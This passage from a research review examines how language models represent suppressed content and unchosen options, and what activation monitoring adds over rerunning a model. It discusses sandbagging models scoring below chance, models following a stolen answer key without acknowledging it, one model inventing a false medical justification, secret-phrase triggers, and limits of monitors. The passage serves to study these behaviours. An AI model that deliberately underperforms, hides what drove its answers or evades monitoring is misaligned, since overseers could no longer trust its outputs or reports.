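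Tan and colleagues tracked when the answer appears in the activations, but their measure can't show whether a sandbagging model also stores the correct answer. After removing the intent direction, they compared distances between activations for questions on which the model gave the same letter with distances for questions on which it gave different letters. A ratio near 1 means the activations hold no sign of the letter yet. During sandbagging, though, the letter the model gives is usually wrong. A correct answer stored separately would barely affect the ratio, especially if it took up only a few of the thousands of dimensions.

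Llama's score of 6.5% is better evidence. A model that ignored the questions would be right about a quarter of the time. To score so low, Llama must have used some information about which option was correct to avoid it, and because it replied with a single letter, it had to do this internally before answering. It may not have worked out the answer, though, since a model could score that low by always picking the most absurd option. The argument also doesn't apply to models that don't score below chance. One circuit-broken Qwen model gave the same letter to every question, which requires no knowledge of the answers, and Cedar could imitate a weaker model's mistakes without first finding the right answer.

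Researchers could test this by training a probe on sandbagging runs to identify the correct option before the model commits to a letter. The probe would have to beat 33%, the accuracy possible by ruling out the wrong letter the model is about to give and guessing among the other three. Researchers could then delete the information the probe uses. If Llama had been using that information to avoid the right answer, deleting it should raise the model's score from 6.5% towards the 25% expected from random guessing, but no higher.

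## Effects of suppressed content on writing and reasoning

A probe can find a forbidden word in a model's activations even if the word changes nothing the model writes. Testing for influence means changing the suppressed content, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes. If $s$ is a secret word in the prompt and $c$ is the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to keep the secret, then the secret influences the output $y$ if

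$$p(y \mid s, c) \neq p(y \mid s', c)$$

for some other word $s'$. The pairwise comparisons after refusals didn't include such a test. It compares only outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see, though it doesn't show where in the model the influence arises.

### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. A reader, normally the same model in a fresh conversation, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

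The instructions for the two stories differ only in the word, so a general effect of prohibitions can't explain correct matches. Such an effect complicated the white bear results.

None of the stories contained its secret word, but readers often matched them correctly. With "violin" as the secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". These are the percentages of correct matches for the five main models:

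| Model | Given the word, no secrecy | Told not to reveal it | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 or more | 79 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 78 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97 or more | 78 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 or more | 71 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 42 | 9 |

The first column of figures shows that, by default, a model that reads only "Your word is 'violin'" usually writes something recognisably about violins. The next column shows how much of the word's influence remains under the secrecy instruction, which made no difference for Opus.

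Scores far below 50% in the last column mean that readers consistently chose the wrong story. When Opus had to avoid every association with "patience", it wrote about a man hurling a plate at a wall, so its story seemed less related to patience than one hiding some other word. A reader who expected this could reverse every answer and be right 75% of the time for Opus. Holtzman and West told readers to look for conspicuous absences, which raised the score for Opus to 60% but left Llama's at 39%.

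With up to 20 guesses, readers named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction therefore protects the word from someone who has no idea what it is, but much less from someone checking whether it is a particular word.

Sonnet's stories can reveal a secret by what they leave out. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret was, except when the secret was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The prohibition suppressed the model's default setting, and anyone who had read the other stories could notice that the lighthouse was missing.

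The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the significance tests treat each model's 420 trials as independent. The trials reuse the same 15 stories, in 105 pairs, with two orders and two target words per pair. A few stories could account for GPT-5.4's 42%, since its reader was always right about "entropy" and never about "bracket". The larger effects are more reliable because they recur across models. With 15 randomly chosen nouns, the four models that had scored above 70% still scored between 60% and 70%.

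Secrets also leak only when the writing task leaves the model enough choices. Readers did no better than chance at detecting the secret in short jokes, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Holtzman and West suggest that a story requires many nearly arbitrary choices, such as its setting, and that even a slight influence from the secret can decide them. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable in their stories, while detection reached about 84% for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B.

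In the decoy condition, the model had instructions to focus on a second word instead of the secret one, and to mention neither. Readers detected Llama's secret word 51% of the time, down from 79%, but detected the decoy 71% of the time. For Opus and DeepSeek, detection of the secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points, and the decoys leaked at rates between 58% and 74%. Sonnet showed no such shift.

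Holtzman and West take this as a sign that leakage follows whatever the model attends to. They add that, over 75 decoy trials, readers named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. With numbers that small, no overlap would occur about one time in five even if the two were unrelated. In Llama, one influence replaced the other, which is better evidence, although the experiment didn't measure attention.

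### Knowledge a model is told to ignore

The story experiment puts the secret in the prompt, but similar tests can show whether a model manages to ignore knowledge stored in its weights.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and asked them for the probabilities of later events. Some of these events happened before the models' training data ended, and others after. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between events the models could know about and events they couldn't. When the models wrote out their reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet a gap remained. Knowledge of later events seems to have improved the forecasts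 without appearing in the text.

To check whether the later events were just harder to predict, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither could know about. This is good evidence against the explanation that the later events were harder, though it comes from only one pair of models.

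In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of a product. When asked directly, the models always denied knowing it. But they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Familiarity alone could explain the higher ratings, but not why the models rated harmful household chemicals 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts. Some of the gap may come from clues in the names, which a person who had truly never heard of the items could also use, and the study had no human comparison.

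Models can sometimes avoid revealing knowledge they are supposed to withhold. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), models played characters who were present for a conversation but couldn't hear or understand it. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the fact the character missed. Eleven open models mentioned the fact from their own scene more often than the twin's fact, by 67 percentage points for foreign speech and 72 for inaudible speech. For five of six proprietary models, the difference was at most 9 points. Gemma 4 31B didn't leak inaudible speech at all in one version of the test, but changing only the layout of the scene data raised its leakage to 62 points.

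### The Balloon Effect

Developers can also suppress a behaviour by filtering the model's output. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested what happens when such a filter blocks the ways a trait can show in the output, one at a time. They started from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, if a teacher that loves owls writes lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists can come to prefer owls too, although no list mentions them. An obvious defence is to ban the digits the teacher overuses.

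Kim and Choi used two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and 16 traits. Eight of the traits were a love of a particular rare animal, and the other eight were emotions. Some teacher models got their trait from a system prompt beginning, for example, "You love ravens", and others got it from fine-tuning. The teachers continued lists in six formats that contain no words, such as three-digit numbers and DNA-like strings.

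For each teacher, the researchers found the character it overused most at a given position, compared with a neutral teacher. They banned that character there, generated new lists and looked for the next excess, stopping when none rose above a noise threshold. A teacher prompted to love slugs slightly overused 8 as the second digit. Banning that 8 revealed an excess of 3 as the third digit, and banning that 3 revealed an excess of 8 in the same position. After the third ban, no excess rose above the threshold.

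Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format for prompted teachers, 131 showed an excess at the start and 102 showed a new one after the first ban. Comparisons between neutral prompts produced no new excess in 24 runs.

The figure of 102 is too high as a count of how often a particular trait reappeared in a new form, because between 73% and 96% of the first few links in a chain were tendencies that all the traits shared. A prompt about any animal, loved or hated, makes the model follow the list's existing pattern less closely. Kim and Choi therefore applied identical bans to all eight animal teachers and to the neutral one. They split each teacher's output in two and checked whether one half resembled the other more than it resembled any other teacher's output. It did in 45 of 48 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance, so the lists still contained something specific to each animal.

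The name suggests that pressure builds up inside the model, but a ban doesn't work that way. It acts on the final probabilities. If $A$ is the set of tokens still allowed after the text $x$, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

$$p_A(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w \mid x)}.$$

For the same preceding text, the filter doesn't change the activations or the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed tokens. The trait was already influencing the model's other choices. Once the ban forces a different character, the text that follows also changes, and new excesses can develop. Kim and Choi could still identify the trait in the activations at every stage. This is less surprising than it would be with an instruction to keep a secret, because the filter doesn't directly change the model's computation.

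In a harsher test, Kim and Choi banned every digit, so the snail teacher could not write numbers at all. It then wrote "snail" in 1.9% of list items. When they banned the name, fragments such as "sna" made up 2.6% of items, and when they banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%. A real filter would probably discard such answers, so this shows how a trait can surface under extreme restrictions, not what would happen in ordinary use.

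### A trait as a concept and as a push on one token

The prompted teachers' numbers reflected the animals' size and speed. Across 28 animals, teachers prompted with larger and faster animals wrote relatively more numbers of 700 and above and fewer below 300. The balance between these high and low numbers correlated with the logarithm of body weight (0.50) and the logarithm of top speed (0.49).

To test whether the model's representation of size and speed caused this, Kim and Choi held the activations along those two directions at their neutral values while the teacher wrote. The spread between animals fell by about half, and the correlation with speed fell from 0.57 to −0.20. Holding two random directions fixed changed neither measure. This shows that the concept of an animal the output never mentions influences which digits the teacher writes, which decoding alone could not show.

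The fine-tuned teachers, trained on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the raven," showed no excess of particular characters in any of 144 combinations. Inside the model, training had mainly raised the probability of the first token of the animal's name. On average, that token became about 130 times more likely within a list of numbers and 15 times more likely after "The capital of France is". Training a teacher to dislike an animal raised the token's probability just as much as training it to like one.

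When Kim and Choi banned digits and the animal's name, the chub teacher wrote "chum" and the quoll teacher wrote "quinoa" and "quell". When they also banned the first piece of the name, the replacements no longer had any measurable connection with the animal.

The prompted trait and the trained trait are both live pushes, in the sense used earlier, but they need different detectors. A concept vector built from texts about snails would probably detect the prompted trait and could miss the trained one. The logit lens might show "sn" gaining probability in the trained model, but that trace could be just a piece of a word, so it wouldn't show that the model likes snails or represents anything about them at that point.

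Training can leave broader traces than this. This recipe rewarded the model for writing the name, so a push toward the name's first token is a natural result. The Taboo models, whose training never contained their secret word, probably learned something broader. Kim and Choi also note earlier work in which student models picked up fine-tuned preferences from number lists, so such lists can evidently carry a trait even when no single character stands out.

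The last experiment tested what students learn from the teachers' numbers. Kim and Choi identified 16 attention heads in Qwen that carry the prompted trait to the output. While the raven and snail teachers wrote ordinary numbers, the researchers replaced these heads' activations with the neutral teacher's. Students picked up a preference 46% weaker than when the researchers replaced a random set of heads. The heads therefore influence both the numbers and a model trained on them.

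Kim and Choi found that a ban on 14 digit features cut transfer to students by 74%, more than replacing the heads did. This result doesn't fully support their conclusion that filters can't stop a prompted trait and that developers should intervene on these internal pathways. Both estimates are imprecise and come from one pair of animals in one model. After the ban, the two teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before, so visible differences between lists are a poor guide to what a student will learn from them.

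### Ethical concerns raised and dropped in reasoning

Suppressed content can also show up in a model's written reasoning. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 requests for practical advice that had an ethical side, first unchanged and then with an instruction to leave ethics out. In one request, the user has missed an important deadline and let down a team, and the added instruction asks for damage control without discussing honesty or morals.

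DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models whose responses included its reasoning. Without the instruction, 99 of its 100 answers included some consideration of values, and in 57 it rejected the request's framing and gave no tactical advice. With the instruction, it never rejected the framing in this way, and 89 answers included no consideration of values. But in 83 of those 100 cases, it raised the excluded concern in its reasoning and then dropped it. The concern was absent from its reasoning in the other 17, and it never objected before complying.

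This is clear evidence that the concern was present, but not that it influenced anything. The judges, five other models, counted a case even if the reasoning named the concern only to exclude it, as in "the user doesn't want ethics, so I'll be practical". Since the instruction itself mentions ethics, the model may only be restating its task in many of the 83. As with the cube-shaped Earth, a control could forbid something irrelevant, such as the weather.

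The answers provide a little evidence that suppressed content influenced them. In ten of them, the judges found values disguised as strategy, such as honesty presented as a way to manage risk. However, the judges often disagreed about whether an answer contained disguised values or none.

Even a sincere discussion of ethics in a model's reasoning might not affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentences about ethics, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer changes.

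### Hints that the answer omits

Studies of misleading hints start with evidence that a hint influenced the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Young then searched the 10,506 responses that chose the hinted option for words related to the hint, checking the reasoning and the answer separately.

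| Where the hint words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The share of responses with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% in Qwen3.5 27B to 95% in Step-3.5-Flash. It also depended on the hint. When models followed the stolen answer key, 63% of responses mentioned it only in the reasoning, while 59% of responses that followed the professor acknowledged the hint in both the reasoning and the answer.

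A model that chose the hinted option might have made the same mistake without the hint, but this probably explains only a minority of these cases. Models chose the hinted option in about 30% of all responses. If they got 30% of the questions wrong without a hint, and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, they would choose that option only 10% of the time.

The 55.4% figure is harder to interpret as concealment. The reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens, while many answers were a single letter, which left no room for an acknowledgement. Some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. 6.5% of responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement in the answer.

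In two individual examples, a model's final answer contradicted its reasoning. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly that the answer was A, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, and replied only "C", so the overridden answer was still visible in its written reasoning. On a question about catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but its answer defended the hinted one with a false medical explanation that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

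The 11.8% with no hint words in either place may include paraphrases that the search missed. If the hint changed an answer but the model never mentioned it, researchers can't detect this from the text alone. As with the forecasts, they would have to compare the model's answers with and without the hint, or look at its activations.

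## Options a model represents but does not take

When Step-3.5-Flash worked out that an answer was A and then replied "C", its reasoning included the option it rejected. A model that writes only its choice leaves no such written record. Its activations might still represent the other option and its consequences, or the model might have chosen without working out the other option.

Much of the evidence that seems relevant to whether models represent options they don't take concerns the option they took. Researchers can often predict a model's choice from its activations well before the choice appears in the text, but this does not by itself show that the model also represented the options it rejected.

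### Choices that are decodable before they appear in text

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained logistic-regression probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token. They tested two models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, on two benchmarks, and the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three.

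Some of the probes' success probably comes from information in the prompt. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, the prompt nearly determines the right choice, and a probe could succeed by detecting the mismatch between the request and the tool. One of the benchmarks also took its two kinds of case from separate collections, so a probe could learn to tell the collections apart. A text-only baseline, like the one in *Why2Speak*, would show how much the activations add.

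Steering gives some causal evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a concept vector, built from the same pre-reasoning activations, to steer the models towards or away from a tool call. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, the steered model answered a request to play "Baby Shark" by setting the volume to 100. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the state before the reasoning determined the choice.

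A model's plans can also be decoded from its activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, move through mazes drawn in text. A small network predicted the model's next ten moves from activations at three tokens. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

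Before reasoning, the network got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for independent guesses. That baseline is too low, because a path through a maze tends to repeat the same move several times. The activations may contain a plan, but rough information about the goal's direction could account for some of the score.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran another maze experiment with the same model. They interrupted its reasoning at thousands of points and forced it to choose among the four moves. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. Being able to predict a tool call before any reasoning may therefore be better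 evidence of how easy the decision was than of how reasoning models decide in general.

None of these probes tests for an unchosen option. Arghal and colleagues labelled their data with the moves the model made, so their network learned nothing about the alternatives. The tool-call experiment has only two possibilities, so a probe that detects one identifies the other by elimination.

The changes of preference in the maze come closer to showing that a model represents options it does not take, because a move the model later rejected was sometimes its leading choice. But Okcu and colleagues read those preferences from forced outputs, and an early favourite may have left no internal trace by the end. They also inserted a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct. This switched the model's choice in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5%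 of cases where it was at least 0.95. Showing that the model still represented the second-favourite move as an alternative would require a comparison with the least-favoured move, because a confident sentence might promote that move just as well.

### Content, computation and guidance

Sion set out to decode the unchosen option itself in *Before the Choice*. The study separates three claims that researchers might make about it:

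- Content: the activations contain information about where the unchosen option would have led.
- Computation: the model built or updated that information while deciding.
- Guidance: the information helped to cause the choice.

Separate evidence is needed to show that a model represents a route, that it followed the route, and that it based its choice on doing so. A model could represent a route because it had just read a description of the map, without having followed the route in any sense. It could also follow the route and then choose on other grounds. Sion's experiments test only whether the model represents the route.

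Each test world was a small graph described in text. Gemma 4 31B had to answer A or B to pick the action that led to the better reward. Each action led to its reward through a chain of arbitrarily named states. The model was right in all 60 of the simplest worlds in a preliminary test and in 48 of 60 worlds with four steps. Sion recorded the model's activations at the last token before the answer.

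The original target was the final state on the unchosen branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A program could therefore have found it by picking the lowest number, without tracing either branch.

Sion replaced it with the second state along the unchosen branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. The probe had to be right in two versions of each world, which had different unchosen branches. Independent guesses would achieve this about 2.8% of the time (1 in 36). Sion fixed the probe and the criteria for success in advance, then ran the test once on 293 pairs of worlds. The probe was right in both versions in 2.0% of the pairs. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 19.5%.

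### How the chosen branch gives away the other

The 0.020 result is weak evidence about the model, because this type of probe couldn't reliably identify even a state that the prompt named as the direct result of the chosen action. The probe compared the activations with each candidate name's embedding, which is the same in every prompt. Ordinary linear probes could read the model's choice from the same activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the activations were informative and the name-matching method was at fault.

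Sion then replaced the embeddings with activations from the place in the prompt where the model read each name. The score for the unchosen state rose to about 0.69 of pairs. However, each world had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, and a decoder that found the chosen branch's state and then picked the other one scored 0.818. The new probe's score could therefore come entirely from information about the branch the model took.

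More data wouldn't have helped with this. The worlds had to change so that the chosen branch no longer gave away the answer.

### Matched worlds and the 0.5 bound

In the redesigned worlds, the unchosen branch splits into two continuations: $u$, which leads to a reward, and $v$, which leads to a dead end. The probe has to identify the one that leads to the reward. Each world has a twin in which $u$ and $v$ swap roles. The model's choice, the chosen branch and the list of names are the same in both worlds.

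Sion also put the lines that differ between the prompts after the names the probe uses. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the activations at those names are bit-for-bit identical in the two worlds.

Now take any decoder $g$ that sees only the model's choice, the names and the activations at those names. It gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both. Its accuracy over the pair is

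$$\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[g = u] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[g = v] \le \tfrac12,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The two statements can't both be true, so the accuracy can't exceed 0.5. Guessing at random doesn't help. A decoder that answers $u$ with probability $q$ and $v$ otherwise has an expected accuracy of $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$.

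A probe that reliably beats 0.5 must therefore use information in the activations just before the answer. That result wouldn't prove that the model had explored the unchosen branch, because the prompts differ and the activations might reflect that difference for some other reason, such as the model tracing a path backwards from each reward.

The design also required a different measure of success. Sion had planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds, with 0.25 as the chance level. But a probe might always give the twins opposite answers without having any information about which answer belongs to which twin. It would then be right in both worlds or wrong in both, and would score 0.5 by luck. In simulations, the original rule counted such a probe as a discovery every time. Sion switched to accuracy in single worlds, where this probe scores 0.5, the same as chance.

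An early version of the probe again failed a check on the chosen branch. With more training data and a different layer it passed, and Sion tested it on new worlds:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A state directly linked to the chosen action, from twelve candidates | 0.886 |
| The chosen branch's rewarded continuation | 0.756 |
| The unchosen branch's, with identical activations at the names | 0.521 |
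| The unchosen branch's, with activations at the names free to differ | 0.703 |

The 0.521 has a p-value of 0.18, so it is not distinguishable from guessing.

### Why these nulls don't show absence

The 0.020 result came from a probe that could not decode names. The 0.521 accuracy has a 95% interval of 0.480 to 0.557, so it is also compatible with a weak signal. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test on 600 groups of worlds would have a 35% chance of detecting it, and decided not to run one.

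The probe read one token at one layer, which Sion selected because it worked well for the chosen branch. Information about the unchosen branch could be strongest somewhere else. The score of 0.703 suggests that this information is sometimes available. In that condition, the lines that differ come before the names, so the activations at the names can reflect which continuation leads to the reward. But a decoder that used those activations alone scored only 0.445, so the probe seems to have needed both them and the activations before the answer. Sion made this comparison after seeing the results, and it needs a fresh test.

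Even a firm null result would be unsurprising for this task, because a model can choose correctly by finding the larger reward and tracing its path back to A or B. It doesn't have to work out the route from the smaller reward, so a correct choice doesn't imply that it represented both routes.

Weak evidence suggests that the chosen branch has an advantage. Sion tested worlds in which the chosen branch's continuations swapped roles while the activations at their names stayed identical. The probe scored 0.712, but on only 26 groups of worlds. If this result holds up, the model may carry information about the chosen branch forward to the point where it answers, but not information about the rejected one. That would make rejected options harder to read from the last token, where many probes are applied.

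### Unused correct paths

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent a different kind of unchosen option. They trained small models to find a path through a graph from node 1 to node 2, given a shuffled list of its connections. Each graph had two correct paths, and the models could give either one. The two paths were the same length and shared only their endpoints. Each graph also had a decoy path of that length, which started at node 1 but never reached node 2.

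Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the activations for the whole prompt, from nearly every layer, and trained a second network to compress them into one of 256 codes. They then measured the mutual information between this code $Z$ and each path the model hadn't given:

$$\frac{I(Z;\ \text{unused correct path})}{I(Z;\ \text{decoy})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the code contains more information about the unused correct path. The ratio was calculated only for graphs the model had solved.

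| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict the next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The decoy is a good control, since its connections are in the prompt too. Merely having read about a path can't explain the difference.

But the correct paths also differ from the decoy superficially, because the last node before the goal always appears next to the number 2 in the prompt and no decoy node does. A model that marks the goal's neighbours without following any path would give a ratio above 1. This shortcut would mark one of the two nodes between the endpoints on a short path, and one of the four on a long path. The ratio falls with length, as it would if the model used the shortcut, but longer paths are also harder to find. Separate results for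 each node would help distinguish the two explanations.

This result is compatible with Sion's null results. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used activations from the whole prompt, while Sion's near-chance result depends on what information reached the last token. Ustaomeroglu's models had also trained on millions of these graphs, with either path accepted as an answer. They might well have written the unused path on another attempt, whereas there was good reason to reject the branch Gemma didn't take. A model could plausibly keep track of several good answers and drop a bad one, but no experiment has compared the two cases in the same model.

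### Intent that a model represents but doesn't act on

A model can also represent what someone wants from it and do something else. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either admiration or criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same sentences, and only an earlier clause shows which the sender wants.

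Kwon trained a linear probe on activations from just before the reply and tested it on wordings that were not in its training data. The probe identified the sender's intent perfectly in all six models, while a classifier that counted words was at chance. When the sender only implied the intent, for example by calling the object a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe was 87% to 95% accurate, compared with 65% for counting words.

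The replies were less reliable. Three of the models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, respected a wish for admiration only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon describes the intent as discarded, meaning only that the default reply doesn't act on it. Even that is slightly overstated, because the intent did influence the replies. Senders who wanted criticism got feedback 63% to 80% of the time, while senders who didn't got it 35% to 43% of the time in the three weaker models.

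Steering raised the three models' rates to between 85% and 98%. In the 3B model, three people who didn't know which replies were steered confirmed the improvement. Kwon takes this as evidence that the model has the intent but fails to route it to the output. But the steering pushes every message in the same direction, whatever the sender wants, and at the effective dose it could override an explicit request for criticism. That looks more like making the model appreciative than helping it use the information it represents about each sender. An intervention that gave senders more of whichever they wanted, praise or criticism, would be much better evidence.

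Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this sort of mismatch directly. They used probes to estimate a distribution $q$ over the states the model might believe it is in. They also inferred from its moves how much it values each square, written $g$. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s_a$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb E_{s \sim q}\,[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb E_{s \sim q}\,[g(s_a)],$$

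the value the model gives up by taking $a$ instead of the best action by its own lights. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it.

The estimates behind these figures are unreliable. The inferred values predicted the model's moves in unfamiliar states only 29% of the time before reasoning, barely better than guessing, and 45% of the time afterwards. A model will seem to act against its preferences if the researchers have misjudged them, so some of the fall in the gap may only reflect a better estimate.

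Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall but, when asked about the same maze in a separate run, correctly reported that the wall blocked its way. These reports show that the model could work out where the wall was, but not that it had done so when it moved.

### Which claims about hidden intent hold up

"Hidden intent" can mean that a model is already leaning towards an action it hasn't announced. There is evidence of this for tool calls and for moves in a maze, though some of those decisions may be predictable from the prompt. Tan and colleagues' sandbagging experiments provide similar evidence, since the direction they found controls whether a model underperforms. In each case, the intent concerns what the model goes on to do.

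Kwon's probes support the claim that a model can represent what a user wants and still not act on it. This representation is information about the user. It doesn't show that the model wished to reply differently, because nothing in the experiment suppressed a different reply and the model gave feedback by default.

The experiments on unchosen options don't support the claim that a model secretly favoured another action and an instruction held it back, because none of them includes an instruction that overrides the model's choice. Gemma sometimes took the worse branch, but Sion excluded those worlds from the analysis. In the remaining worlds, Gemma chose the better branch under a plain prompt, so the other branch wasn't a suppressed disposition, however accurately it could be decoded.

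Sion's matched worlds could be adapted to test the claim. Suppose a model can take action A, B or C, and an instruction makes it always choose C. Without the instruction, it would choose A in one world and B in its twin. A decoder that sees only the choice of C and the list of actions can't tell the twins apart, so it can't score above 0.5. If a probe on the activations before the answer beat both that score and a classifier that reads the two prompts, the activations would contain information about the default action that the choice doesn't reveal.

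Researchers could test whether this information can still guide behaviour by running the removal test described earlier with the instruction's effect disabled in the late layers. If it can, the model should choose A in the first world and B in the second, but only while the directions the probe relies on are intact. A general push away from C couldn't produce that pattern.

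## What monitoring gains from suppressed signals

To find out what the flat-earther model would otherwise say, one can delete the sentence that assigns the role and ask again. This rerun needs no access to activations, and it shows the default behaviour directly, whereas reading activations only estimates it. Reading activations is therefore worthwhile only when a rerun is impossible, is too expensive or would not provide the needed information.

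### Rerunning the model

A model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so a useful rerun compares how often a behaviour occurs, not single answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline that does this for thousands of behaviours. It samples 30 replies to a prompt, looks for something unexpected, edits the prompt and samples again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars.

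The researchers then asked whether activations could help predict the results of such edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. None of the three improved its predictions for either model tested.

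The tools changed some of Opus's predictions, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually described both what the edit would alter and the behaviour in question, without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The group includes developers of the activation oracle and the natural language autoencoder, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

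A rerun works best when, as in these examples, the behaviour has a cause in the prompt that an auditor can delete. If training produced the behaviour, the override is in the weights, and the auditor may have no earlier version of the model for comparison. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, the auditor doesn't know what phrase to add to the prompt. An agent that has worked for hours may already have sent money or deleted files, and a second attempt would take as long as the first and might go differently. A rerun also can't show what the model represented at the time, such as whether it took the situation for a test.

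### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for cases where nobody knows what to look for. The tool uses two extra copies of the model under study.

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers save its activation $r$ at one token and one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the network. They rescale it to length 1.
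2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt with $r$ in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads $z$ but never sees $r$, and outputs a guess $\hat r$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close guess, and adjusts the reconstructor to make closer guesses.

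The researchers score the pair by the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert r - \hat r \rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert r - \bar r \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the guesses miss by 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

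An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text up to some token and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

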